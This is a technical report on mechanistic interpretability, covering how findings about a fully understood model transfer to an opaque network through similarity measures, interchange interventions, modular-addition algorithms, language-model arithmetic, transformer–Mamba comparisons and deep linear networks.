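# Transferring mechanistic findings from a fully understood model to an opaque neural network

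## What it means to study one network through another

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic units. Training, not a programmer, sets the weights, the numbers that determine how strongly one unit affects the next. Anyone who has the network can print every weight and intermediate value. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab see "something of a paradox" here, because a person can follow all of a model's arithmetic and still not know whether it is safe to deploy. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain a network's mechanism, meaning its internal parts and the causal steps by which they turn an input into an output.

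Researchers usually look for a network's mechanism by analyzing the network directly. They can also study it through a second model that they already understand. In this report, a known model is one whose computation people can follow step by step. An opaque model is a trained network whose outputs people can see but whose computation they do not understand. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) proposes comparing an unknown system's internals with those of a simpler or better understood system, instead of asking how to interpret the unknown system's activity.

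Philosophers of science use the term "surrogative reasoning" for learning about one thing by investigating a stand-in. *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* (Páez, 2024) applies the term to rule lists and small decision trees that approximate a large model's predictions. Páez points out that these surrogates are odd because they describe another model, whereas a toy model in physics describes the same piece of the world as a full-scale one. His surrogates capture statistical correlations between the large model's inputs and outputs, but a claim about mechanism must also account for the values the network computes in between.

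### The inference in four steps

Call the known model A and the opaque one B. The reasoning runs as follows.

1. Understand A: establish which internal values it computes, in what order, and what each is for.
2. Compare A with B: give both the same inputs, record their internal values, and look for an alignment map, a function that says which part or direction of one model corresponds to which variable or direction of the other.
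3. Intervene on A: set one of its internal values by hand and observe what changes downstream.
4. Conclude something about B: the part of B that corresponds to the altered value plays the same role there.

The third step is safe because it concerns a model that researchers already understand, but the fourth is a claim about a different network. If researchers go on to make the matching intervention inside B, they are testing a prediction drawn from A, and the result could refute it. Otherwise, the conclusion depends entirely on the comparison in step 2. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) similarly separates discovery within a model, which yields candidate mechanisms for the network under study, from discovery beyond it, which requires independent evidence. That requirement also applies to claims about a second network.

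One reason to study an opaque network through a known model is the size of the search. A quantity such as a running total may sit in one neuron of the opaque network or in any set of neurons, and the Stanford AI Lab researchers call the resulting number of hypotheses astronomically large. Three neurons form seven non-empty sets, and a layer of 1,000 neurons forms about $10^{301}$. With a known model, researchers still face the same number of hypotheses, but they know which quantity to look for and exactly what output should follow if a candidate is the right one.

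The other reason is that some networks do not permit the direct experiment. A company may offer a model only through an interface that returns text, and a neuroscientist may have recordings from a brain but no way to set its neurons to chosen values. Grant calls such systems "causally inaccessible", meaning that researchers cannot change their internal values, even if they can read them.

### Known models and levels of access

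Known models come in several forms, and the form affects what can be compared. An algorithm has variables but no neurons, so researchers have to write its variables as numbers before comparing it with a network. An equation may directly give the representation, which is the vector of internal activations a network produces for an input at a given layer or time step. A hand-written network has neurons, with weights that a person chose so that each neuron would do a stated job.

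Finally, some networks are trained to be readable. One method, which the Stanford AI Lab researchers call interchange intervention training, starts from an algorithm and trains a network to behave as the algorithm would, even when someone overwrites a chosen part of the network with a value from another input. The network still learns from data, but the training pushes a particular variable into a particular place. In all these cases, "known" may cover only one task. An algorithm for adding numbers can fully account for a language model's addition without explaining the rest of what the model does.

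Access to the opaque model matters just as much. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) takes its terms for levels of access from security and software testing. Black-box access lets a user design inputs, submit them and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds some view of the inner workings, such as neuron activations. White-box access is full access, including weights, activations, gradients (the derivatives that training uses to adjust weights) and the ability to train the model further. The four-step inference depends on whether an experimenter can only see outputs, can also read activations, or can also edit them. White-box access always includes editing. In principle, so does what the paper calls de facto white-box access, in which outsiders may run any procedure on a model but cannot copy its parameters.

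### Four conclusions of rising strength

"B works like A" can mean at least four things.

At minimum, studying one network through another can mean that the two models give the same outputs on the inputs someone has tried. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) survey measures of this in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*. The simplest is disagreement, the share of inputs on which two classifiers choose different classes. They warn that close agreement may only reflect easy inputs, and that the models may diverge on inputs unlike the training data. They also note that two models with the same outputs may still have quite different representations, although clearly different outputs do imply that the representations differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer alone accounts for the difference.

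A stronger conclusion is that both networks contain the same information. If A computes a running total, someone can recover that total from B's activations.

B may carry a quantity without using it, because the quantity can lie along directions that have no effect on B's output. Grant calls these directions the behavioural null space. Saying that both models use the same information means that later layers depend on it, so that changing it changes the output in the way A predicts.

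The strongest conclusion is that A and B run the same algorithm, meaning that they compute the same intermediate values, which feed into each other in the same causal order from input to output. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, borrow this level of description from the vision scientist David Marr, who placed it between input-output behavior and physical details. The same algorithm can have many implementations, which are concrete networks with different numbers of neurons and different weights, so two networks can share an algorithm even if they look nothing alike neuron by neuron. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) takes one circuit from each network (a circuit is the subset of components and connections that carries out a given task) and proves upper and lower bounds on how far the two share an interpretation, in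 terms of how similar their representations are. The bounds assume, among other things, that the distance between two implementations depends only on a chosen set of observable components.

These grades are ordered by the strength of the claim about the mechanism, but a stronger claim does not always imply the weaker ones. For instance, two networks can hold the same information and produce different outputs. Neuroscientists developed a similar list over decades. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, they came to distinguish what a component represents from what downstream neurons pick up, and both from what stays constant across implementations.

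### Comparing activations

All the comparison tools start from a representation matrix, which contains the activations of the $p$ neurons in one layer of a network on $N$ inputs. Each row corresponds to an input and each column to a neuron. $X$ denotes the known model's matrix and $Y$ the opaque model's.

Suppose an algorithm adds three numbers by computing $x+y$ first and then adding $z$, so it holds two intermediate values, the partial sum and the third number. For the inputs [1, 3, 5], [4, 5, 6] and [2, 0, 1], its rows are (4, 5), (9, 6) and (2, 1). Now suppose an opaque network has two neurons in the layer of interest, and their activations on the same inputs are (9, −1), (15, 3) and (3, 1). The first neuron holds the sum of the algorithm's two values and the second holds their difference, although the numbers look unrelated.

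Representational similarity analysis (RSA) gets round the mismatch by comparing distances between inputs, never the neurons themselves. It takes the distance between every pair of rows in $X$, does the same for $Y$, and correlates the two lists:

$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y)=\mathrm{corr}\big(\{\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert\}_{i<j},\ \{\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert\}_{i<j}\big).$$

In the example, the algorithm's distances are about 5.1, 4.5 and 8.6. The network's are each $\sqrt 2$ times as large, so the correlation is exactly 1. This result depends on the distance measure. Euclidean distance is unaffected by rotation, but the neuroscientists who introduced RSA compared rows by their correlation, and Klabunde and colleagues list that version as sensitive to rotation.

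Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares tables of inner products. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, brought it to the study of neural networks. After subtracting each column's mean, its linear form is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator looks like a comparison of neurons, since it adds up the squared inner products between every column of $X$ and every column of $Y$. It equals the result of multiplying the tables $XX^{\top}$ and $YY^{\top}$ entry by entry and adding up, and those tables hold the inner products between inputs. The denominator fixes the scale, so that the score lies between 0 and 1. It is 1 for the adding example.

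Linear regression takes a more direct line and tries to predict one representation from the other. With centred columns, the score for predicting the opaque model from the known one is

$$R^2_{X\to Y}=1-\frac{\min_W\lVert Y-XW\rVert_F^2}{\lVert Y\rVert_F^2},$$

the share of the variance in $Y$ that the best linear map $W$ accounts for. Direction matters here. If a large network contains the algorithm's two values along with hundreds of unrelated ones, regression from the network to the algorithm can score 1 while regression from the algorithm to the network scores close to 0. The high score shows that the network contains what the algorithm computes; the low one shows how little of the network the algorithm covers.

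Stretching one direction more than another affects the three scores differently. Multiplying the algorithm's second value by ten changes the rows to (4, 50), (9, 60) and (2, 10). When these are compared with the original rows, RSA drops to about 0.60 and CKA to about 0.87, but the regression score stays at 1 because a linear map can undo the stretch.

Researchers disagree about whether a score should change when a representation is stretched. The argument for ignoring stretching is that the next layer of a network can cancel any invertible linear change, since replacing the activations $X$ by $XA$ and the next weights $W$ by $A^{-1}W$ leaves the output unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues reply that such changes do affect training, and that networks trained from different random starting points tend to agree in their large directions of variation. They also prove that when a layer has at least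 as many neurons as there are inputs, any score that ignores all invertible linear changes gives the same value for every representation of full rank. Regression on the three adding inputs comes close to this, because any two neurons whose centred columns are not multiples of each other would predict the algorithm's values perfectly, even if they had nothing to do with addition.

Model stitching tests a correspondence by running it. Take the early layers of one network, pass their output through a map $T$, and feed the result into the later layers of another:

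$$\tilde f = f_B^{\text{late}}\circ T\circ f_A^{\text{early}}.$$

Researchers freeze both networks and train only $T$, either on the correct answers or on the outputs of one of the two networks. They then compare the composite's accuracy with that of the intact receiving network. A small drop in accuracy means that the later layers could use what they received. Stitching ignores any difference that $T$ can undo. An unrestricted linear $T$ can undo every invertible linear change. Grant limits $T$ to a matrix with orthonormal rows times a single scale factor, which in networks of equal width allows only a rotation or reflection and a change of overall size.

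The table lists these properties for the versions given above. The invariances of the first three follow the surveys by Klabunde and colleagues and Kornblith and colleagues.

| Tool | Changes that leave the result as it was | Access needed to the opaque network |
|---|---|---|
| RSA with Euclidean distance | Reordering of neurons, rotation, reflection, constant shift, overall scale | Read activations |
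| Linear CKA | The same as for RSA | Read activations |
| Linear regression | The same, and any invertible linear change to the predicting side | Read activations |
| Stitching with a free linear map | Any invertible linear change to the side that supplies the activations | Edit activations if it receives, read them if it supplies |

An unchanged score is not a guarantee of unchanged function, nor the reverse, as deep linear networks make plain.

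### Swapping a value from one input into another

Intervention provides another kind of evidence. The Stanford AI Lab researchers explain it with the three-number sum. Suppose a network with three hidden neurons, L1, L2 and L3, adds three numbers without error. The hypothesis is that the network follows the same steps as the algorithm, with the partial sum $x+y$ in L3 and the third number in L1.

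An interchange intervention replaces an internal value computed on one input with the value computed on another. For example, on the base input [1, 3, 5], the algorithm computes the partial sum 4 and the output 9. On the source input [4, 5, 6], it computes the partial sum 9 and the output 15. If we rerun the algorithm on the base input but replace its partial sum with the one from the source, the output must be 9 + 5 = 14, because the third number is still 5.

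Researchers then do the same to the network. They run it on [4, 5, 6], save the activation of L3, run the network on [1, 3, 5], and replace L3's activation with the saved one. An output of 14 is evidence that L3 carries the partial sum. If L3 carried only $y$, the swap would give 1 + 5 + 5 = 11. If L3 played no part, the output would stay at 9. A neuron carrying $x$ alone would give 12, but so would one carrying $y+z$, and distinguishing those two takes a different source input. One swap is therefore never enough, so researchers repeat the test over many pairs of inputs.

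The share of swaps that come out as predicted is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). For a set $P$ of pairs, each with a base input $b$ and a source input $s$,

$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(b,s)\in P}\mathbb 1\Big[B_{L\leftarrow L(s)}(b)=A_{V\leftarrow V(s)}(b)\Big].$$

Here $V$ is a variable of the known model, $L$ is the part of the opaque model that supposedly matches it, and the arrow means "overwrite with the value from $s$". The bracket is 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. If every source is the same as its base, the swap changes nothing and IIA reduces to how often the two models' outputs agree, as Geiger and colleagues observe. When sources differ from their bases, a network can have perfect accuracy on its task but imperfect IIA, which means that it reaches the right answers without using $L$ the way the known model uses $V$.

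An IIA score is specific to one alignment map. Geiger and colleagues define such a map in two parts. The first part sorts the network's neurons into groups, one for each variable of the algorithm and one for neurons that match no variable. In the adding network, L2 might belong to this last group. The second part translates each group's activations into values of its variable. If two inputs produce the same activation in L3 but have different partial sums, no consistent translation exists and the proposed match is false.

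Geiger and colleagues work through a case in which the network matches the algorithm by construction. The task is to decide whether two pairs of shapes are alike, meaning that both contain equal shapes or both contain unequal ones. The algorithm checks each pair for equality and then compares the two results. The small network, written by hand, does the same, using four neurons in the first hidden layer for the first pair's result and four for the second's. Three possible shapes in four positions give 81 inputs. There are therefore 6,561 combinations of a base input and a single source input, and 531,441 when each result comes from its own source. Code published with the paper confirms that the network and the algorithm agree on all of these combinations.

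The same architecture can also learn the task from examples. Its weights then don't show whether it follows the algorithm. The verdicts may not be stored in separate groups of four neurons, so the experimenters first have to learn a rotation of the hidden layer that isolates them.

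## Modular addition: one task, several algorithms

The simplest way to transfer a finding is to assume that a second network trained on the same task works like the first. The universality hypothesis is the more general claim that different networks that learn similar tasks converge on similar internal solutions. If it is true, one reverse-engineered network can serve as the known model for many others.

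Modular addition is now a standard test case for this. It is addition that wraps around, as on a clock face, so 10 + 3 is 1 modulo 12. Researchers can run a small network on every possible pair of numbers and write the candidate algorithms as equations.

### A transformer that adds by rotating

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered a transformer that adds modulo 113. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, in this case the two numbers and an equals sign, and turns each into a vector called its embedding. Attention layers then copy information between tokens, in proportions that the network computes from the input, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process the result at each token. This transformer has one attention layer and one MLP with 512 neurons. Each neuron applies the ReLU function, which keeps positive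 values and replaces negative ones with zero. The last step produces a score, or logit, for each of the 113 possible answers, and the network's output is the answer with the highest logit.

The training data covered 30% of the 12,769 pairs. The network memorised those quickly, but needed about 10,000 passes through them to answer the remaining pairs correctly. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. The network's final algorithm works as follows, where $w_k=2\pi k/113$.

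1. The embedding places each number $a$ on a circle, at the point $(\cos w_k a,\ \sin w_k a)$. The frequency $k$ is how often the numbers wind round the circle, and the network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. The attention layer and the MLP add the two angles through trigonometric identities. The cosine of the summed angle, for instance, is the product of the two cosines minus the product of the two sines.
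3. For every candidate answer $c$, the readout computes $\cos w_k(a+b-c)$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer.
4. The readout adds up the five cosines. They all peak together only at the right answer, and elsewhere they largely cancel.

The clearest evidence comes from the readout, the matrix that maps the 512 neurons to the 113 logits. It uses almost only ten directions, a cosine and a sine direction for each frequency. The activations along these directions follow $\cos w_k(a+b)$ or $\sin w_k(a+b)$, and these formulas explain between 93% and 98% of the variance. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the ten directions, the loss (the error that training minimises) halved, and when they removed them, it rose to 5.27. Giving all 113 answers equal probability would produce a lower loss, 4.73.

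Their evidence for step 2 is less direct. When they replaced the activations of 433 neurons with simple polynomials in sines and cosines of a single frequency, the loss rose by only 3% and accuracy did not change. This shows what these neurons compute, but not how attention and the ReLUs compute the products in the identity.

### The clock and the pizza

If universality held in its simplest form, a slightly different transformer would follow the same steps. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Clock and the Pizza*, using addition modulo 59. They trained a standard transformer and a second one with constant attention, so that both numbers always contribute equally. They gave the name "clock" to the algorithm described above.

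The clock has to multiply, because its identities contain products. Attention can supply them, since it multiplies the information it copies by proportions that also depend on the input. With constant attention, the MLP receives only the average of the two embeddings. On a single circle, the average is the midpoint between two points:

$$\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}\cos wa+\cos wb\\ \sin wa+\sin wb\end{pmatrix}=\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\begin{pmatrix}\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\end{pmatrix}.$$

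The midpoint lies on a line whose angle is half that of the sum, and the midpoint's distance from the centre depends on the difference $a-b$. The MLP still has to double the angle. It can do this with absolute values, because $|\cos t|-|\sin t|$ approximates $\cos 2t$ and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. Zhong and colleagues call this the pizza algorithm because each answer corresponds to a pair of opposite slices. They confirmed the doubling by running the MLP on every input. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) later described how the MLP doubles the angle as a form of numerical integration.

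The two algorithms give a candidate answer $c$ these scores:

$$Q_{\text{clock}}=\cos w(a+b-c),\qquad Q_{\text{pizza}}=\Big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\cos w(a+b-c).$$

In addition modulo 7 with a single frequency, $k=1$, the seven numbers lie on the circle, and four unordered pairs add up to 0.

| Pair | Midpoint | Clock's score for the answer 0 | Pizza's score for the answer 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
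| 0 and 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | (−0.90, 0) | 1 | 0.90 |
| 1 and 6 | (0.62, 0) | 1 | 0.62 |
| 2 and 5 | (−0.22, 0) | 1 | 0.22 |

All four midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Two of them are at 180°, but doubling that angle gives a full turn, so they also point to 0. The clock gives the right answer the same score for every pair. The pizza multiplies that score by $|\cos(\pi(a-b)/7)|$, which is 1 when $a=b$ and about 0.22 for 2 and 5. Under either algorithm, the nearest wrong answers score 0.62 times as much as the right one. The right answer therefore leads by 0.38 in the clock but by only 0.08 for 2 and 5 in the pizza, where a little noise could produce a wrong answer. A second frequency helps because the factor for the same pair is 0.90 at $k=2$.

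If we treat the clock as the known model and the constant-attention transformer as the opaque one, an intervention shows that the transfer fails. Zhong and colleagues kept one circle of the embedding and deleted the rest. The constant-attention network's accuracy dropped to zero at particular differences $a-b$, as the pizza formula predicts, while the standard network's accuracy did not depend on $a-b$. The constant-attention network solved 32.8% of pairs with one circle and 91.4% with three, while the standard network solved all pairs with three.

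On isolated circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's logits, but the clock formula still explained about 75%. A researcher who tested only the clock formula could have wrongly concluded that the network roughly followed it.

### Two measures for sorting networks

To classify many networks automatically, Zhong and colleagues turned the differences into two numbers. One is gradient symmetricity. For an input pair and a candidate answer, they compute the direction in which a small change to the first number's embedding raises the logit fastest, and do the same for the second number. If $g_a$ and $g_b$ stand for these two directions, the measure is their cosine similarity, averaged over a random sample of cases:

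$$s_g=\operatorname{mean}\ \frac{g_a\cdot g_b}{\lVert g_a\rVert\,\lVert g_b\rVert}.$$

The pizza algorithm depends only on the sum of the embeddings, so the two directions agree and $s_g$ is 1. For an ideal clock with one circle, the similarity is $\cos w(a-b)$, which averages to zero over all pairs. The constant-attention network scored 99.37%, while the standard one scored 33.36%.

The other measure, distance irrelevance, concerns the logit of the correct answer, $L_{a,b}$. It divides the typical spread of this logit among pairs with the same difference by its spread over all pairs:

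$$q=\frac{\frac1p\sum_{d}\mathrm{std}_i(L_{i,i+d})}{\mathrm{std}_{i,j}(L_{i,j})}.$$

An ideal pizza gives 0, because the difference determines the logit. An ideal clock gives every correct answer the same logit, so the ratio would be 0/0. A trained clock still has some noise, which pushes the ratio towards 1 because it has little to do with the difference. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the standard one 0.85.

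Zhong and colleagues then varied how much of the attention they kept, from none to all. As attention increased, networks of a fixed width switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock. Wider networks switched at higher levels of attention. Networks near the boundary may be hybrids, in which some circles work as clocks and others as pizzas.

### Are they one algorithm after all?

Two papers from 2025 argue that these algorithms differ less than they appear to. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat clock and pizza as two ways of carrying out a more abstract procedure, which they call the approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. A neuron in a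 trained network is less precise, responding to a range of answers that sit close together on the circle for its frequency. Neurons at other frequencies respond to other ranges, and the right answer is the one their ranges share.

To support this, they replaced first-layer neurons with fitted sums of one sine wave in $a$ and one in $b$. The networks remained accurate across a large share of the training settings they tried, for plain MLPs, pizzas and clocks alike. As further support, they prove that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only logarithmically with the modulus, and the counts in their trained networks fit a logarithmic curve.

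Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and reject the distinction itself. In their model, a first-layer neuron computes $\cos(wa+\phi)+\cos(wb+\phi')$ before the ReLU. If its two phases are equal, this expands to

$$\cos\phi\,(\cos wa+\cos wb)-\sin\phi\,(\sin wa+\sin wb).$$

Every such neuron depends on only two quantities, the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint, up to a factor of two. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and looked at the first-layer neurons of a single frequency in each. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance, and the points filled a disc, whereas a true clock would place them on the rim. The supposed clock's neurons were also most active when $a$ and $b$ were close, a pattern that was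 meant to identify a pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

That is strong evidence about the first layer, but it is harder to reconcile with Zhong and colleagues' finding that the two networks failed in different ways when all but one circle was deleted. Averaging across the clock network's several frequencies can't have hidden the difference, because only one circle remained. However, the standard network was not an ideal clock, since its gradient symmetricity was 33%, well above the ideal clock's zero.

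Part of the dispute is over how much detail an algorithm should include. Even McCracken and colleagues still refer to "very different pizza or clock circuits" beneath the shared template. Anyone who wants to transfer a finding needs to know which level it belongs to. Both networks have periodic neurons and combine several frequencies to single out the answer, but only the pizza network fails on pairs from opposite sides of a circle. The unifying account also allows for differences between architectures. If a network receives the two embeddings side by side instead of summed, the points lie on a torus (the surface of a doughnut), whereas in the other networks they fill a disc.

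### Addition in pretrained language models

All of these networks do only modular addition. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) used the clock to guide its analysis of three language models trained on general text (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B). The models did ordinary addition of two numbers from 0 to 99, with accuracies of 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0%, respectively.

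The known and opaque models were compared by fitting a formula to the activations at a number's token. The formula combines a straight line with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line and one circle together trace a helix, so the whole structure is called a generalised helix. The period of 10 makes sense because the last digit repeats every ten numbers.

They then ran GPT-J on a prompt with the wrong first number and replaced the activation at that number with the helix formula's value for the correct number. In the best layer, this raised the logit of the correct sum by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the real activation. Using a polynomial instead raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal relevance.

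Patching also showed which parts of GPT-J perform the addition. A small set of attention heads (the parts of an attention layer that copy information independently), mostly in layers 9 to 14, moves the helices of both numbers to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for $a+b$, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark also wrote formulas for the inputs of the most influential 1% of neurons. When they inserted the values from these formulas and set all other neurons to their average, GPT-J kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real values.

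Kantamneni and Tegmark did not establish how GPT-J combines two helices into one. They suspect it uses the trigonometric identities, but they could not isolate these in the model, and they note that Nanda and colleagues could not either. This gap is serious because the clock and pizza algorithms both start with numbers on circles and end with the angle of their sum, and differ in the step between. The interventions therefore show that GPT-J uses the quantities expected under the clock algorithm, in roughly the expected order, but not that it combines them as the clock does.

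There are other reasons for caution. The helix for $a+b$ had less causal effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models. For multiplication by 1.5, the helix formula raised the correct logit by 5.16, less than the 6.65 from simply keeping the directions along which the activations vary most. Kantamneni and Tegmark also cite Nikankin and colleagues' competing view that language models do arithmetic with a collection of neuron-level heuristics rather than a definite algorithm.

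### From a Transformer to a Mamba

A harder test of universality is to compare models with different architectures. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, which has no attention heads. Mamba reads text token by token and updates a running state at each step. Both models were trained on the same collection of text, so they differ mainly in architecture.

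Single neurons matched poorly across the two. Wang and colleagues therefore trained sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large dictionary. For every feature in Pythia they searched all layers of the Mamba for the feature whose activity correlated with it best over a million tokens. Picking the best of so many candidates inflates the result, so the average needs something to stand against:

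| What they matched with Pythia's features | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Features of the same Pythia, from a second autoencoder | 0.806 |
| Features of another Pythia, trained from a different random start | 0.725 |
| Features of the Mamba | 0.681 |
| Features of a random autoencoder | almost always below 0.2 |

Retraining the same architecture reduces the similarity somewhat, and switching to a Mamba reduces it only a little more. But the best-matched features tend to be simple ones that respond to a single word or punctuation mark. Two matched complex features may respond to the same theme but fire most strongly on different examples, which lowers their correlation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this prevented them from identifying any feature specific to one architecture. Even a high correlation shows only that both models represent the same information, and they may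 use it differently.

As an application, Wang and colleagues studied induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern, such as predicting B after "A B … A". Researchers already knew the circuit for this in transformers. One attention head records at each token which token came before it, and a second head uses that record to find what followed the earlier A. Guided by this circuit, Wang and colleagues swapped values along chosen paths inside the Mamba model. Changing the running state in layer 17 lowered the logit for B most. The state received the crucial information at the token after B, where a component that blends neighbouring tokens had merged A and B.

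The algorithm carries over in the sense that both models store a token together with its predecessor and look the pair up later, but its location does not. In the transformer, the information passes directly from B to the second A, whereas the Mamba first stores it one position late. An experimenter who used the transformer's position would have intervened in the wrong place in the Mamba. Wang and colleagues found the same delay in an early look at the task of completing a sentence with its indirect object, and they do not know its purpose. They describe their comparison of the circuits as qualitative.

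### What a shared task and architecture license

Knowing how one network performs a task can suggest what to look for in another. Kantamneni and Tegmark knew to look for circles because of small networks that did only modular addition. But a shared task is poor evidence for any particular mechanism, even when the second network answers every question correctly. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) constructs three idealised networks for modular addition from different combinations of cosine and square waves, and proves that all of them reach perfect accuracy as they grow wider, so in that limit they can't be distinguished by their outputs.

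A shared architecture narrows the possible algorithms less than one might hope. Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers with varying attention and width to full accuracy, and only 34% had circular embeddings. Among transformers with two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. The other networks arranged the numbers along lines or more tangled curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of those networks for later study. Clock and pizza are thus the leading algorithms within a minority of the networks that solve the task.

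Seemingly minor design choices can also change how many frequencies a network uses. McCracken and colleagues report that a one-layer MLP without a trainable embedding uses every available frequency, 29 of them for a modulus of 59. With a trainable embedding or a second layer, it uses only a handful, and the researchers do not know why. Some seemingly important changes don't affect accuracy. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that a trained two-layer network still gives perfect answers with many other functions in place of its ReLUs.

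Findings from one network can hold for similar networks trained on the same task. Nanda and colleagues got broadly the same results when they changed the number of layers, the amount of training data and the prime modulus. Evidence for transfer across tasks is mixed. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended their analysis from modular addition to other group operations, such as the composition of permutations. McCracken and colleagues report that later work on permutations found a different kind of circuit under identical conditions, although they believe their own template covers both.

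Researchers therefore need to measure how well a result holds in each new network. For a transformer trained on modular addition, this means deleting all but one of its circular representations of the numbers and checking which input pairs it gets wrong.

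## Deep linear networks: one function, many representations

Similarity scores are an appealing way to test whether two networks work alike because they only require reading activations, whereas deleting a circle requires editing the network. It is hard to know what a given score rules out for transformers, because nobody can list all the ways they might solve a task. We can use algebra to derive the full list for deep linear networks.

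In a deep linear network, each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. With two layers, an input $x$ produces the hidden vector $W_1x$ and the output $W_2W_1x$. The product of two matrices is a single matrix, so the network can't compute anything that one layer couldn't. But it has a hidden layer, and researchers can derive exactly how much that layer can change without affecting the output. The linear network is therefore the fully understood model here, and the open question is whether the results carry over to nonlinear networks.

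### Changing the hidden layer but not the output

For any invertible matrix $G$,

$$W_2W_1=(W_2G^{-1})(GW_1).$$

The readout $W_2G^{-1}$ cancels the change to the first layer, but the hidden vectors still change from $h$ to $Gh$. If $H$ holds the original hidden vectors, one row per input, the table of inner products changes from $HH^{\top}$ to $HG^{\top}GH^{\top}$. The table is guaranteed to stay the same only if $G^{\top}G$ is the identity matrix, which makes $G$ a rotation or a reflection. RSA and linear CKA depend only on this table, so any other $G$, apart from a change of overall scale, can change their scores.

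Suppose $W_1$ and $W_2$ are both the identity matrix, so that the network copies its input. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) then have hidden vectors at right angles, with a cosine of 0. Now take

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad G^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The hidden vectors become (1, 0) and (1, 1), and their cosine rises to $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.71. The new readout subtracts the second hidden neuron from the first, so the outputs are still (1, 0) and (0, 1).

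Two inputs have only one distance between them, so RSA requires more inputs. With (−1, 0) and (0, −1) added, RSA between the two networks is 0.56 and CKA is 0.80, even though the networks compute the same function. Linear regression still scores 1.

It is even easier to construct two networks that have identical hidden layers but compute different functions. Suppose both networks have the identity as their first layer, but the second network's readout swaps the two hidden neurons. Every similarity score between the hidden layers is at its maximum because the layers are identical, yet the first network maps (1, 0) to (1, 0) and the second maps it to (0, 1). Comparing outputs would reveal this difference, but it would not help in the earlier case, where the outputs already agree.

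### Four types of solution

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derive equations for all two-layer linear networks that reach the lowest possible training error, provided the hidden layer is not a bottleneck. They distinguish four types of solution by what else the network minimises.

The differences are visible in a tiny network with two inputs, one hidden neuron and one output, $b(ax_1+cx_2)$. Its only training example pairs the input (2, 0) with the target output 2. The network fits this example perfectly whenever $ab=1$. The weight $c$ has no effect in training, because the second input is zero.

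| Type of solution | What it minimises, besides the error | Weights in the example | Hidden activation (up to sign) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | $ab=1$, any $c$ | Any value but 0 |
| Least-squares | Size of the overall map, $\lVert W_2W_1\rVert^2$ | $ab=1$, $c=0$ | Any value but 0 |
| Minimum representation norm | Hidden activations and readout weights, $\lVert W_1X\rVert^2+\lVert W_2\rVert^2$ | $a=0.71$, $b=1.41$, any $c$ | 1.41 |
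| Minimum weight norm | All weights, $\lVert W_1\rVert^2+\lVert W_2\rVert^2$ | $a=b=1$, $c=0$ | 2 |

Here the columns of $X$ are the training inputs. The least-squares condition determines the network's output for the second input, which it never saw in training, but not how the two layers divide the computation. In a wider network many divisions are possible, since the hidden layer can also carry information irrelevant to the task, as long as the readout cancels it. Braun and colleagues demonstrated this with a task in which a network learns where items belong in a hierarchy. They found a solution whose hidden vectors, plotted as points, outline an elephant.

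The two minimum-norm types have no such freedom. Any matrix $M$ factors into $USV^{\top}$, where $S$ is a diagonal matrix of stretches and the columns of $U$ and $V$ are orthonormal. If $M$ is the least-squares map, a minimum-weight-norm network splits the stretches evenly between its layers:

$$W_1=R\sqrt S\,V^{\top},\qquad W_2=U\sqrt S\,R^{\top}.$$

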